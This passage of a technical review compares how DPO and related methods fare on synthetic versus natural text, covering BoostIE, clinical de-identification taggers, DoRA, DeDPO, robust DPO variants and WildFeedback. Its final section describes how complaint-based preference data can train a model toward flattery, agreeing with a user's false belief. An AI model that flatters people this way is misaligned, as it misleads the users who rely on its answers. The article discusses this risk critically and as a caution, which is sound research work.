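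BoostIE deals with this in two steps. First, a base model like SynthIE extracts facts twice, once with the constraint and once without. A second model then reads the passage and both lists and writes the final answer. If one list has Dollard where the other has Douglas, the second model can learn to drop the fact. To teach it this, Šakota and West removed up to three entities from the knowledge base for 40 percent of its training passages and deleted the matching facts from the correct answers.

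Both models are versions of Flan-T5 with about 250 million parameters. The base model trained on 300,000 of the synthetic passages and the second model on another 100,000. BoostIE had no task training on natural text until the DPO step.

### About 600 preference pairs

Šakota and West then built a small preference dataset:

1. They trained a classifier on 5,000 synthetic passages and 5,000 passages from random Wikipedia articles. On new passages it told the two apart 98 percent of the time.
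2. They ran it on text from REBEL and kept the texts that it rated most likely to be ordinary Wikipedia text.
3. GenIE and SynthIE each extracted facts from every selected text.
4. GPT-4 chose the better of the two lists. If neither was good, they discarded the text.
5. They ran DPO on about 600 of the resulting pairs, with another 100 for validation.

Training took about 20 minutes on one 12-gigabyte graphics card, with β at 0.1 and five passes over the data.

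In these pairs, people wrote the prompts, and models generated the answers and labels. The answers are off-policy because BoostIE generated none of them, but they may still be close to what it would generate. All three models use the same rigid notation, which leaves little room for differences in style, and BoostIE's base model is a smaller SynthIE model.

The classifier was trained to separate synthetic text from natural text, but all the text in REBEL is natural. It therefore ranks highest the REBEL texts least like the synthetic ones, which may not be the most typical of Wikipedia. No experiment compared its selections with a random sample from REBEL, so its accuracy does not show how much it helped.

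### Scores on both kinds of text

The synthetic test set has 10,000 passages, and for some of them, entities were removed from the knowledge base, as in training. For the natural test, Šakota and West drew 50 random Wikipedia passages of up to four sentences each. Six students unfamiliar with the project marked which candidate facts each passage expressed, and one of the paper's authors settled disagreements. The table also includes ReLiK, then the leading model for the task, which was trained on REBEL. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

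| Model | Micro F1, synthetic | Micro F1, Wikipedia | Macro F1, synthetic | Macro F1, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthIE, retrained on 400,000 passages | 35.30 ± 0.68 | 8.76 ± 4.96 | 36.25 ± 1.12 | 5.35 ± 2.11 |
| ReLiK | 21.79 ± 0.53 | 23.99 ± 16.38 | 12.92 ± 0.56 | 8.33 ± 1.35 |
| BoostIE | 52.35 ± 0.63 | 19.33 ± 10.12 | 48.81 ± 1.39 | 13.49 ± 2.77 |
| BoostIE with DPO | 52.28 ± 0.59 | 34.93 ± 11.97 | 48.29 ± 1.50 | 20.87 ± 4.13 |

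DPO raised micro F1 on natural text from Wikipedia by 15.6 points and left the synthetic score unchanged, which narrowed the generalization gap from 33.0 points to 17.4.

With only 50 passages, the size of the gain is very uncertain. The intervals for micro F1 on Wikipedia overlap, running from 9.2 to 29.5 without DPO and from 23.0 to 46.9 with it. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gain is 15.6 ± 15.7 points, which is at the edge of statistical significance. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models were tested on the same passages and a hard passage would tend to lower both scores. The macro F1 intervals narrowly avoid overlapping, with one ending at 16.3 and the other beginning at 16.7.

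The absolute scores on Wikipedia are probably too high. The students judged only facts that at least one of five models had proposed, so any fact that all five missed does not count against recall. If the passages really contained twice as many facts, micro F1 would still be higher with DPO (about 22) than without it (about 13).

Before DPO, the training on synthetic text transferred poorly to natural text. SynthIE lost three quarters of its micro F1 and BoostIE almost two thirds. Part of the drop is due to the difficulty of the natural passages, since even ReLiK, which learned from natural text, reached only 24.0 on them. SynthIE was also retrained on only about a quarter as much data as the 2023 version of the same size. The retrained model scored 42.6 on synthetic passages with no entities removed, while the 2023 version had scored 74.9 on a similar test. A better-trained base model might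 have lost less, or at least fallen from a higher score.

### Which errors DPO removed

Šakota and West also sorted the errors in 50 Wikipedia passages by hand. The table gives the share of passages with each kind of error.

| Error | SynthIE | ReLiK | BoostIE | BoostIE with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts unrelated to the passage | 60% | 14% | 28% | 8% |
| Wrong facts about the right entities | 36% | 28% | 26% | 12% |
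| A similarly named entity in place of the right one | 9% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| All facts centered on one entity | 16% | 0% | 11% | 6% |
| Missing facts | 33% | 38% | 32% | 38% |

The two-pass design had already removed errors like the Carol Douglas one. DPO mainly reduced the share of passages with unrelated facts, from 28 to 8 percent, the only change in the last two columns whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Precision on Wikipedia rose accordingly, from 22.7 to 48.9 percent.

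DPO did not reduce the share of passages with missing facts. Šakota and West suspect this is because GenIE, which supplied some of the preferred answers, learned from REBEL's incomplete lists. Recall still rose from 17.4 to 27.8 percent, though the intervals are wide and overlap. It seems odd that only 38 percent of passages had missing facts when the model found so few facts overall, but a few dense passages could account for most of the omissions. Both SynthIE and BoostIE struggle when a passage mentions many entities, because the synthetic training passages are usually about one or two.

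A policy can also gain precision by listing fewer facts. On synthetic text, DPO moved BoostIE slightly in that direction, raising precision from 57.2 to 59.5 percent and lowering recall from 48.2 to 46.7 percent. Listing fewer facts can't alone explain the result on Wikipedia if recall really rose there.

### Would ordinary fine-tuning have worked as well?

The experiment supports the claim that a few hundred preference pairs built on natural text recovered part of the lost performance. It doesn't show that DPO was necessary, because neither the main paper nor its appendices report the obvious control, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers to the same 600 texts.

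Either outcome is plausible. In the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, the gains from pseudo-labeling came mainly from supervised fine-tuning. If the same holds here, BoostIE mostly needed training on real sentences. But the preferred answer in each pair is only the better of two flawed lists, so fine-tuning would teach the model to copy its omissions along with its correct facts. DPO also uses the rejected lists, many of which probably came from SynthIE and contained the kind of unrelated facts that BoostIE tended to produce. The steep fall in unrelated facts would fit if BoostIE learned from those lists to avoid such facts, but Šakota and West don't report how often GPT-4 preferred each model's output.

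A second control would run DPO on 600 synthetic passages, with candidates and rankings produced the same way. If that helped just as much on Wikipedia, the benefit would come from GPT-4's choices rather than the natural text. Both controls would need only 20 minutes of training per run, but annotating enough passages to distinguish the results would take more work.

### Discarded texts and the limits of Wikipedia

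The second filter drops any text for which neither GenIE nor SynthIE produced a good list, so the preference data leaves out the texts BoostIE most needed to improve on. Šakota and West acknowledge that this may systematically remove harder samples. The filter also works against the classifier, which picks texts unlike SynthIE's training data, because it keeps only those that an older model could already handle. Šakota and West don't report how many texts it removed.

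*Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) notes that REBEL has no negative examples, meaning texts without any facts to extract, so these are probably scarce in the preference pairs too. For example, the correct answer for "He plays the guitar" is an empty list, because the knowledge base can't express the fact unless the reader knows who "he" is. BoostIE's synthetic training included some empty answers after entities were removed, but the DPO step probably added few or none.

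A stronger teacher could fill some of these gaps. GPT-4 only ranked lists that two small models had written, so the preference pairs could be no better than those lists. Šakota and West informally tested GPT-4o as an extractor and found that it did better when given a list of likely entities and a rough draft from SynthIE. Current models could probably write correct answers for many of the discarded texts, although someone would still have to check that they used the right names.

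Wikipedia is also an easy test of how the model handles natural text. Its sentences are factual and carefully edited, and they usually give people and places their full names. These names match the knowledge base unusually well, because it identifies each entity by the title of its Wikipedia page. An email or a forum post might refer to a company by an abbreviation or a nickname. Šakota and West expect BoostIE to have trouble with such text, because a small model can't tell an unfamiliar nickname from an entity that is missing from the knowledge base. They also trained the classifier on Wikipedia passages collected in the same way as the test passages. This is reasonable for a developer who has samples of users' text, but it leaves the method largely untested on kinds of text nobody planned for.

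### The same step in patient records

Two studies of clinical notes also report scores on both synthetic and human-written text, though they use supervised training rather than DPO. The task is to find names, dates, addresses and other identifying details so that hospitals can remove them. Privacy law makes real notes scarce, so synthetic ones are attractive.

Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026), in *Measuring the gap*, had five small language models write notes of two or three sentences with the identifying details marked. They trained two kinds of tagger on 20,000 notes per category and tested them on new synthetic notes and on i2b2, a collection of real ones. These are the average F1 scores:

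| Detail | Synthetic notes | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 99.7 | 2.7 |
| Contact details | 99.8 | 10.3 |
| Dates | 94.5 | 43.0 |
| Names of people | 87.5 | 30.4 |

The model scored almost perfectly on synthetic addresses but failed almost completely on real ones. Doubling the training data from 10,000 notes to 20,000 added 4 points for real contact details and less than 2 for anything else. The real notes are about 14 times as long as the synthetic ones, and the scoring requires exact boundaries, so differences in length and labeling habits may explain part of the drop.

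Synthetic training text was only part of the problem, however. Taggers trained on Ai4Privacy, another synthetic dataset with a much larger vocabulary, scored 36.1 on real addresses and 64.4 on real names. Taggers trained on a small set of natural legal texts did worse than those trained on the synthetic notes on everything except addresses. Evidently, natural text from a different field can match the target text less well than synthetic text from the same field.

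The drop was much smaller in Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*. Like the SynthIE team, they chose the labels before generating the text. A program sampled up to about 50 patient attributes, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a German hospital discharge letter with placeholders for the identifying details, and the program filled in the placeholders. When they left out the sampled attributes, all 100 test letters described cardiology cases.

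A tagger trained on these letters scored 99.7 on new synthetic letters and about 89 on GraSCCo, a set of 63 letters that medical experts created to resemble real ones. The greater variety of its training letters may explain why it transferred much better than the taggers in the other study. But Lehmann and Werthebach counted correct characters, which is more lenient than requiring exact boundaries, and GraSCCo does not contain real patients' letters.

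The researchers then fine-tuned the tagger on about 50 of the expert-written letters at a time and tested it on the rest, which raised its score to 96.3. Training on the expert-written letters alone gave 95.6, a difference within the variation between test splits. In this case, ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen human-written examples with human labels closed most of the gap.

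## Ways to fit preference data to the text a model will meet

Šakota and West could build their 600 preference pairs because they knew BoostIE had to work on Wikipedia and they could collect text from it. Other developers may have only a small budget for human labels, or no sample of what their users will write. After release they have plenty of users' text but hardly any labels for it. On-policy sampling doesn't solve these problems, because it supplies neither the users' prompts nor their judgments. The methods below differ mainly in what a developer has to know about the target text.

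### Weighting pairs by how much they resemble the target

Suppose a dataset mixes answers that people preferred with others that a model added later. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, propose a method called DoRA that keeps all the answers but gives some examples less weight. It first trains classifiers to distinguish answers from the target source, which in practice means the ones people chose, from the other answers. If a classifier gives an answer a probability c of coming from the target source, then

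$$w = \gamma\,\frac{c}{1 - c}$$

estimates how much more common such an answer is in the target source than in the other one. The factor γ corrects for the sizes of the two sets. With sets of equal size, an answer with c at 80 percent is four times as common in the target source, and one with c at 20 percent is a quarter as common. DoRA combines these ratios for all the answers to a prompt into one weight, h. An extra term in the denominator keeps h from exploding when a classifier is almost certain.

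The training loss for a batch of b examples is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \log\left( \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \exp\left( \frac{h_i\, \ell_i}{\lambda} \right) \right),$$

where ℓ_i is the ordinary loss of example i and λ controls how strongly training concentrates on examples with high losses. Take two pairs with losses of 2 and 0.7, and set λ to 1. If both have a weight of 1, the first pair supplies 79 percent of the total weight in the update. If its answers look unlike the target and h is only 0.2, its share drops to 13 percent. A high loss can come from a useful hard case or from a bad example, and h is meant to separate the two.

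Zhu and colleagues added two answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct to each original pair, then trained models with methods that learn from ranked lists, including LIRE and a list version of DPO. They used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the datasets' own chosen answers. The table gives win rates without and with DoRA.

| Training method | Dialogue, Mistral 7B | Dialogue, Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries, Mistral 7B | Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B |
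|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for lists | 75.0 → 78.0% | 81.0 → 82.5% | 53.3 → 55.3% | 54.5 → 59.0% |
| LIRE | 72.8 → 84.0% | 82.0 → 84.5% | 82.5 → 81.0% | 82.5 → 83.8% |

The classifier weights matter most for LIRE. On the dialogue task with Mistral, concentrating on high losses without these weights lowered LIRE's win rate from 72.8 to 65.0 percent.

DoRA did not help DPO on UltraFeedback, where the length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 18.8 to 18.3. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because UltraFeedback's chosen answers come from many models, so the classifiers have no single target source to learn. On the original dialogue pairs alone, DoRA raised DPO's win rate with Mistral from 74.8 to 75.4 percent. Robust DPO, an older method that corrects for random label errors, reached 77.8 percent.

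People wrote the dialogue prompts and the Reddit posts, but the shift was artificial, and the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A model wrote the "target" answers in the dialogue data, and people chose them. The results therefore show that DoRA can limit the damage from added answers, but they don't show that it helps a model move to a new kind of text. A classifier might also recognize Mistral's additions by style alone, in which case DoRA would favor examples for their style.

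### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A developer might pay people to label a quarter of the pairs, let a model label the rest, and train on everything. The model's errors would then outnumber the human corrections. DeDPO, which Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, developed for image generators, uses the human labels to estimate those errors and remove their effect:

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\hat{z}) \;+\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{human-labeled pairs}} \big[\, \ell(z) - \ell(\hat{z}) \,\big].$$

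Here ℓ is the DPO loss of a pair under a given label, ẑ is the AI label, and z is the human label. The first term uses AI labels for every pair, including those that people also labeled. The second term measures how much the AI labels distort the loss and adds the correction.

Imagine 1,000 pairs that set the drainage reply against the list of tips. An AI judge picks the drainage reply in 40 percent of them, while people would pick it in 70 percent. People label 250 pairs drawn at random. On those pairs, they pick the drainage reply about 30 points more often than the AI judge does, so the corrected share is 40 plus 30, or 70 percent. The weight in style-debiased DPO cancels one known difference in style, while this correction covers any average error that shows up in the human sample. If the AI labels contain no information, the method should do about as well as the human labels alone.

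Pham and colleagues tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B supplied the AI labels. The scores come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
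| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO matched the results of full human labeling with a quarter of the human labels. The score differences are small, but regenerating the test images with other random seeds changed DeDPO's scores by only about 0.01. On a second dataset the gains were smaller, and for SD1.5, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels scored 0.03 higher than DeDPO. All the scores came from models, so people may not see the same improvement.

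One result doesn't fit the theory. DeDPO scored 21.90 on SD1.5 with labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time. Labels no better than chance should have left DeDPO near the 21.76 it reached with human labels alone, as happened on SDXL.

Pham and colleagues also looked at how AI labels go wrong. Qwen agreed with people on about 80 percent of pairs, and its errors followed patterns. It favored images in the requested artistic style but often missed that words such as "8k" ask for realism. People leaned toward realistic images, even ones that ignored the requested style or left out details. The team found these patterns by inspecting examples and didn't count them, but they also ran an experiment that compared Qwen's labels with human labels of which they had reversed a random 20 percent:

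| Training method (SD1.5) | Qwen's labels | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| Label smoothing | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| Dr.DPO | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain, and Dr.DPO guards against worst-case noise in the pairs. Both helped when the label errors were random but hurt when the errors came from Qwen. Surprisingly, ordinary DPO performed better with Qwen's errors than with the same number of random ones. This may be because Qwen mostly disagreed with people about close pairs, while the random errors also reversed clear ones.

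The formula should carry over to text, because it needs only a loss that treats each pair as a yes-or-no label. The finding about patterns probably carries over too, since judges of text have consistent biases about length and style. The size of the gain might not carry over. When people label a quarter of the pairs, DeDPO multiplies each disagreement by four, so a pair that the AI labels 0 and a person labels 1 gets a target of 4. The loss for such a pair has no lower limit, so a language model that memorizes individual pairs could keep lowering it by widening the margin. Pham and colleagues mention a related method for language models, but it has to generate new answers during training.

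DeDPO also corrects only the labels. The pairs that people label come from the same pool as the rest, so if a model wrote all the questions about basil, people will be judging answers to machine-written questions.

### Training for the worst case

Without any sample of the target, a developer can try to prepare for a range of possible targets. Distributionally robust optimization does this by minimizing the loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data:

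$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q, P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)\big].$$

P is the distribution of the training data, Q is a distribution the model might meet, D measures the distance between them, and ρ is the largest distance allowed.

Suppose 90 percent of the training pairs come from home gardeners and 10 percent from farmers, and the developer has to choose between two policies:

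| | Loss on gardeners | Loss on farmers | Average with 10% farmers | Average with 50% farmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Policy B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.475 |

Ordinary DPO selects policy A, while a robust method that allows for up to 50 percent farmers selects policy B, because B's worst-case loss is 0.475 and A's is 0.60. If the share of farmers stays at 10 percent, policy B's average loss is about a quarter higher than policy A's. Policy B has the lower average loss only when farmers make up more than 27 percent of users.

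Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two versions for preference data without labeled groups. KLDPO measures distance by the KL divergence, and its worst case gives each existing pair a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left( \frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\tau} \right),$$

where ℓ̄ is the average loss. A small τ makes the method more aggressive. At 0.005, one of the values in the experiments, a pair whose loss is just 0.01 higher than another's gets seven times the weight.

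WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. Its worst case can therefore include examples that are not in the data but are close to ones that are. Finding this worst case exactly takes too much computation, so WDPO instead adds a penalty to the DPO loss when a small change in an example would change the loss sharply.

The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the choice of distance determines which shifts a model is protected against. KLDPO can give more weight to the messiest prompt in a synthetic dataset, but it can't produce a prompt like "basil dying AGAIN" if the data contains nothing similar. WDPO could cover such a prompt if it lay near an existing one, though the survey also warns that the mathematical distance may not match what people consider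 similar.

Researchers disagree about which parts of the data need this protection. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* guards against changes in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards only against errors in the labels, on the grounds that more data will remove the uncertainty about prompts and answers but not the noise in human preferences. That argument works if the additional data comes from users, but more machine-written prompts would not reduce the uncertainty about what people write.

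Xu and colleagues tested DPO and two robust variants, WDPO and KLDPO, on two artificial shifts in preferences. In the first test, the models trained on pairs that a classifier had labeled by how much fear the text expressed, and the test preferences then moved gradually toward anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences and worsened as they moved away, while the robust methods stayed stable. In the second test, the robust methods beat DPO on five scores from a reward model, three of which were not used in training.

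The third test used public benchmarks, and its largest gains are doubtful. The researchers behind *TPO* later trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on other prompts and got a much better result from ordinary DPO:

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | IFEval (precise instructions) | MATH (mathematics) | MuSR (multistep reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Xu and colleagues) | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.01 (Xu and colleagues) | 75 | 22 | 36 |
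| DPO (*TPO*) | 75.4 | 19.5 | 38.0 |
| TPO, 0.5% label uncertainty (*TPO*) | 79.6 | 20.7 | 38.0 |

KLDPO's scores are close to those of an ordinary DPO run with different data and settings. Much of its apparent gain probably comes from being compared with a DPO run that had gone badly. That is a reason to use a gentler method, but not evidence that KLDPO transfers better.

Robust training may also need more data. In Xu and colleagues' theoretical analysis, halving the bound on the error takes four times as many pairs for ordinary DPO and 16 times as many for the robust versions. A better proof might narrow that difference.

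### Separate limits for groups, prompts and preferences

A single distance limit can end up protecting against a shift the developer has no reason to expect. TPO instead sets separate limits for three kinds of shift.

For groups, it gives more weight to those with high losses, up to a set change in their shares. In the example with farmers, a limit of 0.4 would let their share rise from 10 to 50 percent. For prompts, TPO searches for small changes to the numerical vectors that represent a prompt's tokens, chooses changes that raise the loss, and trains on the altered prompt. For preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the labels could be wrong. The worst case then has a simple form:

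$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0).$$

The added term penalizes large margins, so the loss does not keep falling as the margin m grows. When ρ is below one half, the loss is lowest at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). This margin is 2.9 if 5 percent of the labels could be wrong and 1.4 if 20 percent could be.

*TPO* reports tests on the same emotion data under three artificial shifts. The researchers changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and blended two reward functions in new proportions. The table gives the share of pairs that each policy ranked correctly.

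| Method | Qwen 0.5B, no shift | Qwen 0.5B, all shifts | Llama 1B, no shift | Llama 1B, all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.6% | 88.8% | 87.4% |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 84.2% | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| TPO | 87.0% | 85.3% | 90.6% | 88.3% |

WDPO can reduce performance when the shifts it guards against don't occur. On Qwen, it scored 2 points lower than ordinary DPO when nothing changed and 1.6 points higher when everything did. On Llama, it did worse than DPO in both cases. TPO avoided this loss in these tests, perhaps because its limits suited shifts that its own designers had created. On public benchmarks with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the averages were nearly equal, at 28.3 for DPO, 28.0 for WDPO and 28.8 for TPO.

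Swapping in synonyms is a mild test of whether a model can handle natural text. A real question can leave out the pot size, mix two problems or depend on an earlier message. Small changes to the token vectors of a tidy prompt may not resemble any of these. The ranking test also doesn't measure what the policy writes.

### How a complaint becomes a preference pair

Users' conversations supply the prompts that the robust methods can only guess at. They also contain judgments, because people often react to an answer in their next message. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turned such reactions in WildChat, the log of real conversations with ChatGPT, into DPO data:

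1. GPT-4o checks each user message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision.
2. It summarizes what the user seems to want.
3. The conversation up to the disappointing answer becomes the prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected one.
4. GPT-4o answers the same prompt again, with the summary as an instruction, and this becomes the chosen answer.

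If a gardener gets the long list of tips and replies that they only wanted to know why the basil is wilting, the summary might be "wants a short diagnosis". GPT-4o then writes a short diagnosis, which becomes the preferred answer, and the list becomes the rejected one. The complaint is good evidence that the first answer failed, but the gardener never sees the new one. A model predicts what would have satisfied them, so the pair is still partly synthetic.

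About 13 percent of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained a usable signal, and the team made 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model being tuned wrote both answers but had the summary as input only when writing the chosen one. GPT-4o then discarded the pairs in which the chosen answer didn't suit the user better, leaving roughly half.

The main comparison was with UltraFeedback's prompts, for which the team generated new answers in the same two ways. All models had a round of SFT on the chosen answers before DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

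| Training data | Phi 3 mini | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | 34.9% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | 32.5% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| WildFeedback, the model's own answers | 29.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |
| UltraFeedback, the model's own answers | 27.2% | 28.8% | 38.3% |

Shi and colleagues describe WildFeedback as consistently better, and it is better in five of the six comparisons in the table, all except Qwen trained on GPT-4o's answers.

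WildFeedback also tested its models on 540 natural prompts from WildChat users who had contributed nothing to the training data. With GPT-4o's answers as training data, the Llama model tuned on WildFeedback beat the one tuned on UltraFeedback in 45.5 percent of comparisons and lost in 38.8 percent. When the judge also received a checklist of what the user had wanted, the WildFeedback model won 50.8 percent.

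This test is closer to real use than any other in this section, but GPT-4o wrote the training answers, drew up the checklists and judged the results. Its verdicts matched human annotators' 57 percent of the time, while the annotators matched each other 63 percent of the time. The comparison also changed the prompts and the source of the preferences at the same time. Training on the same WildChat prompts with ordinary AI rankings that ignore the complaints would show how much the complaints contribute.

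Later methods learn more from the same follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods. One rewrites unsatisfactory answers in a similar way, and the other uses a reward model that takes each user's long-term history into account. Both beat strong baselines on personalization and instruction following. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) doesn't use preference pairs. Given the user's follow-up, the model recomputes the probability of each token in its earlier answer and trains toward those new probabilities. Training on WildChat this way improved scores on standard benchmarks without lowering other abilities, though those benchmarks don't measure whether the users would have been happier.

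### Noise, privacy and flattery

Most users never say what they think of an answer. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, *WildReward* (2026) found that only 1 percent of follow-up messages were positive. WildFeedback found signs of dissatisfaction in more than twice as many conversations as signs of satisfaction, so this kind of data mainly reflects unhappy users who complained and continued the conversation.

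Complaints are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which is the signal used to identify rejected answers. Some complaints are unjustified, as when a user objects to a correct refusal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether training on the content of users' feedback, and not just on whether it was positive, improves a model. It helped on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, whose longer and more complex questions come from real users. This is discouraging because such data should help most with real requests.

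Nonverbal signals from users could fill some of the gaps. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their gaze by webcam while they read answers. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent and nearly tripled the relative improvement in answers after DPO on eight models. The workers knew they were in a study, and ordinary users may behave differently.

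Plain conversations raise privacy problems too, though less obviously than webcam recordings. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families, and one of WildFeedback's signs of satisfaction is a user sharing personal details. Rewriting the answer leaves those details in the prompt. A developer could try to remove them automatically, but the taggers that Cornelius and Rinaldi trained on synthetic notes missed nearly all the addresses in real ones. Methods that build a long-term profile of each user need even more personal data.

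Flattery is harder to filter out because agreeing with the user can look like a good answer. Suppose the gardener rejects the correct drainage reply and insists that the basil needs more water. The summary may be "wants advice on watering more", GPT-4o may write that advice, and DPO will train the model to prefer it to the correct answer. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the new answer safe and filtered out some harmful conversations, but a safe answer can still be wrong. The checklist test would not catch the error either, because the checklist is based on the same complaint and a model that agreed with the user would score well. A developer could reduce the risk by accepting users' complaints about length, tone and missed instructions, but checking disputed facts against an independent source before marking an answer as chosen.
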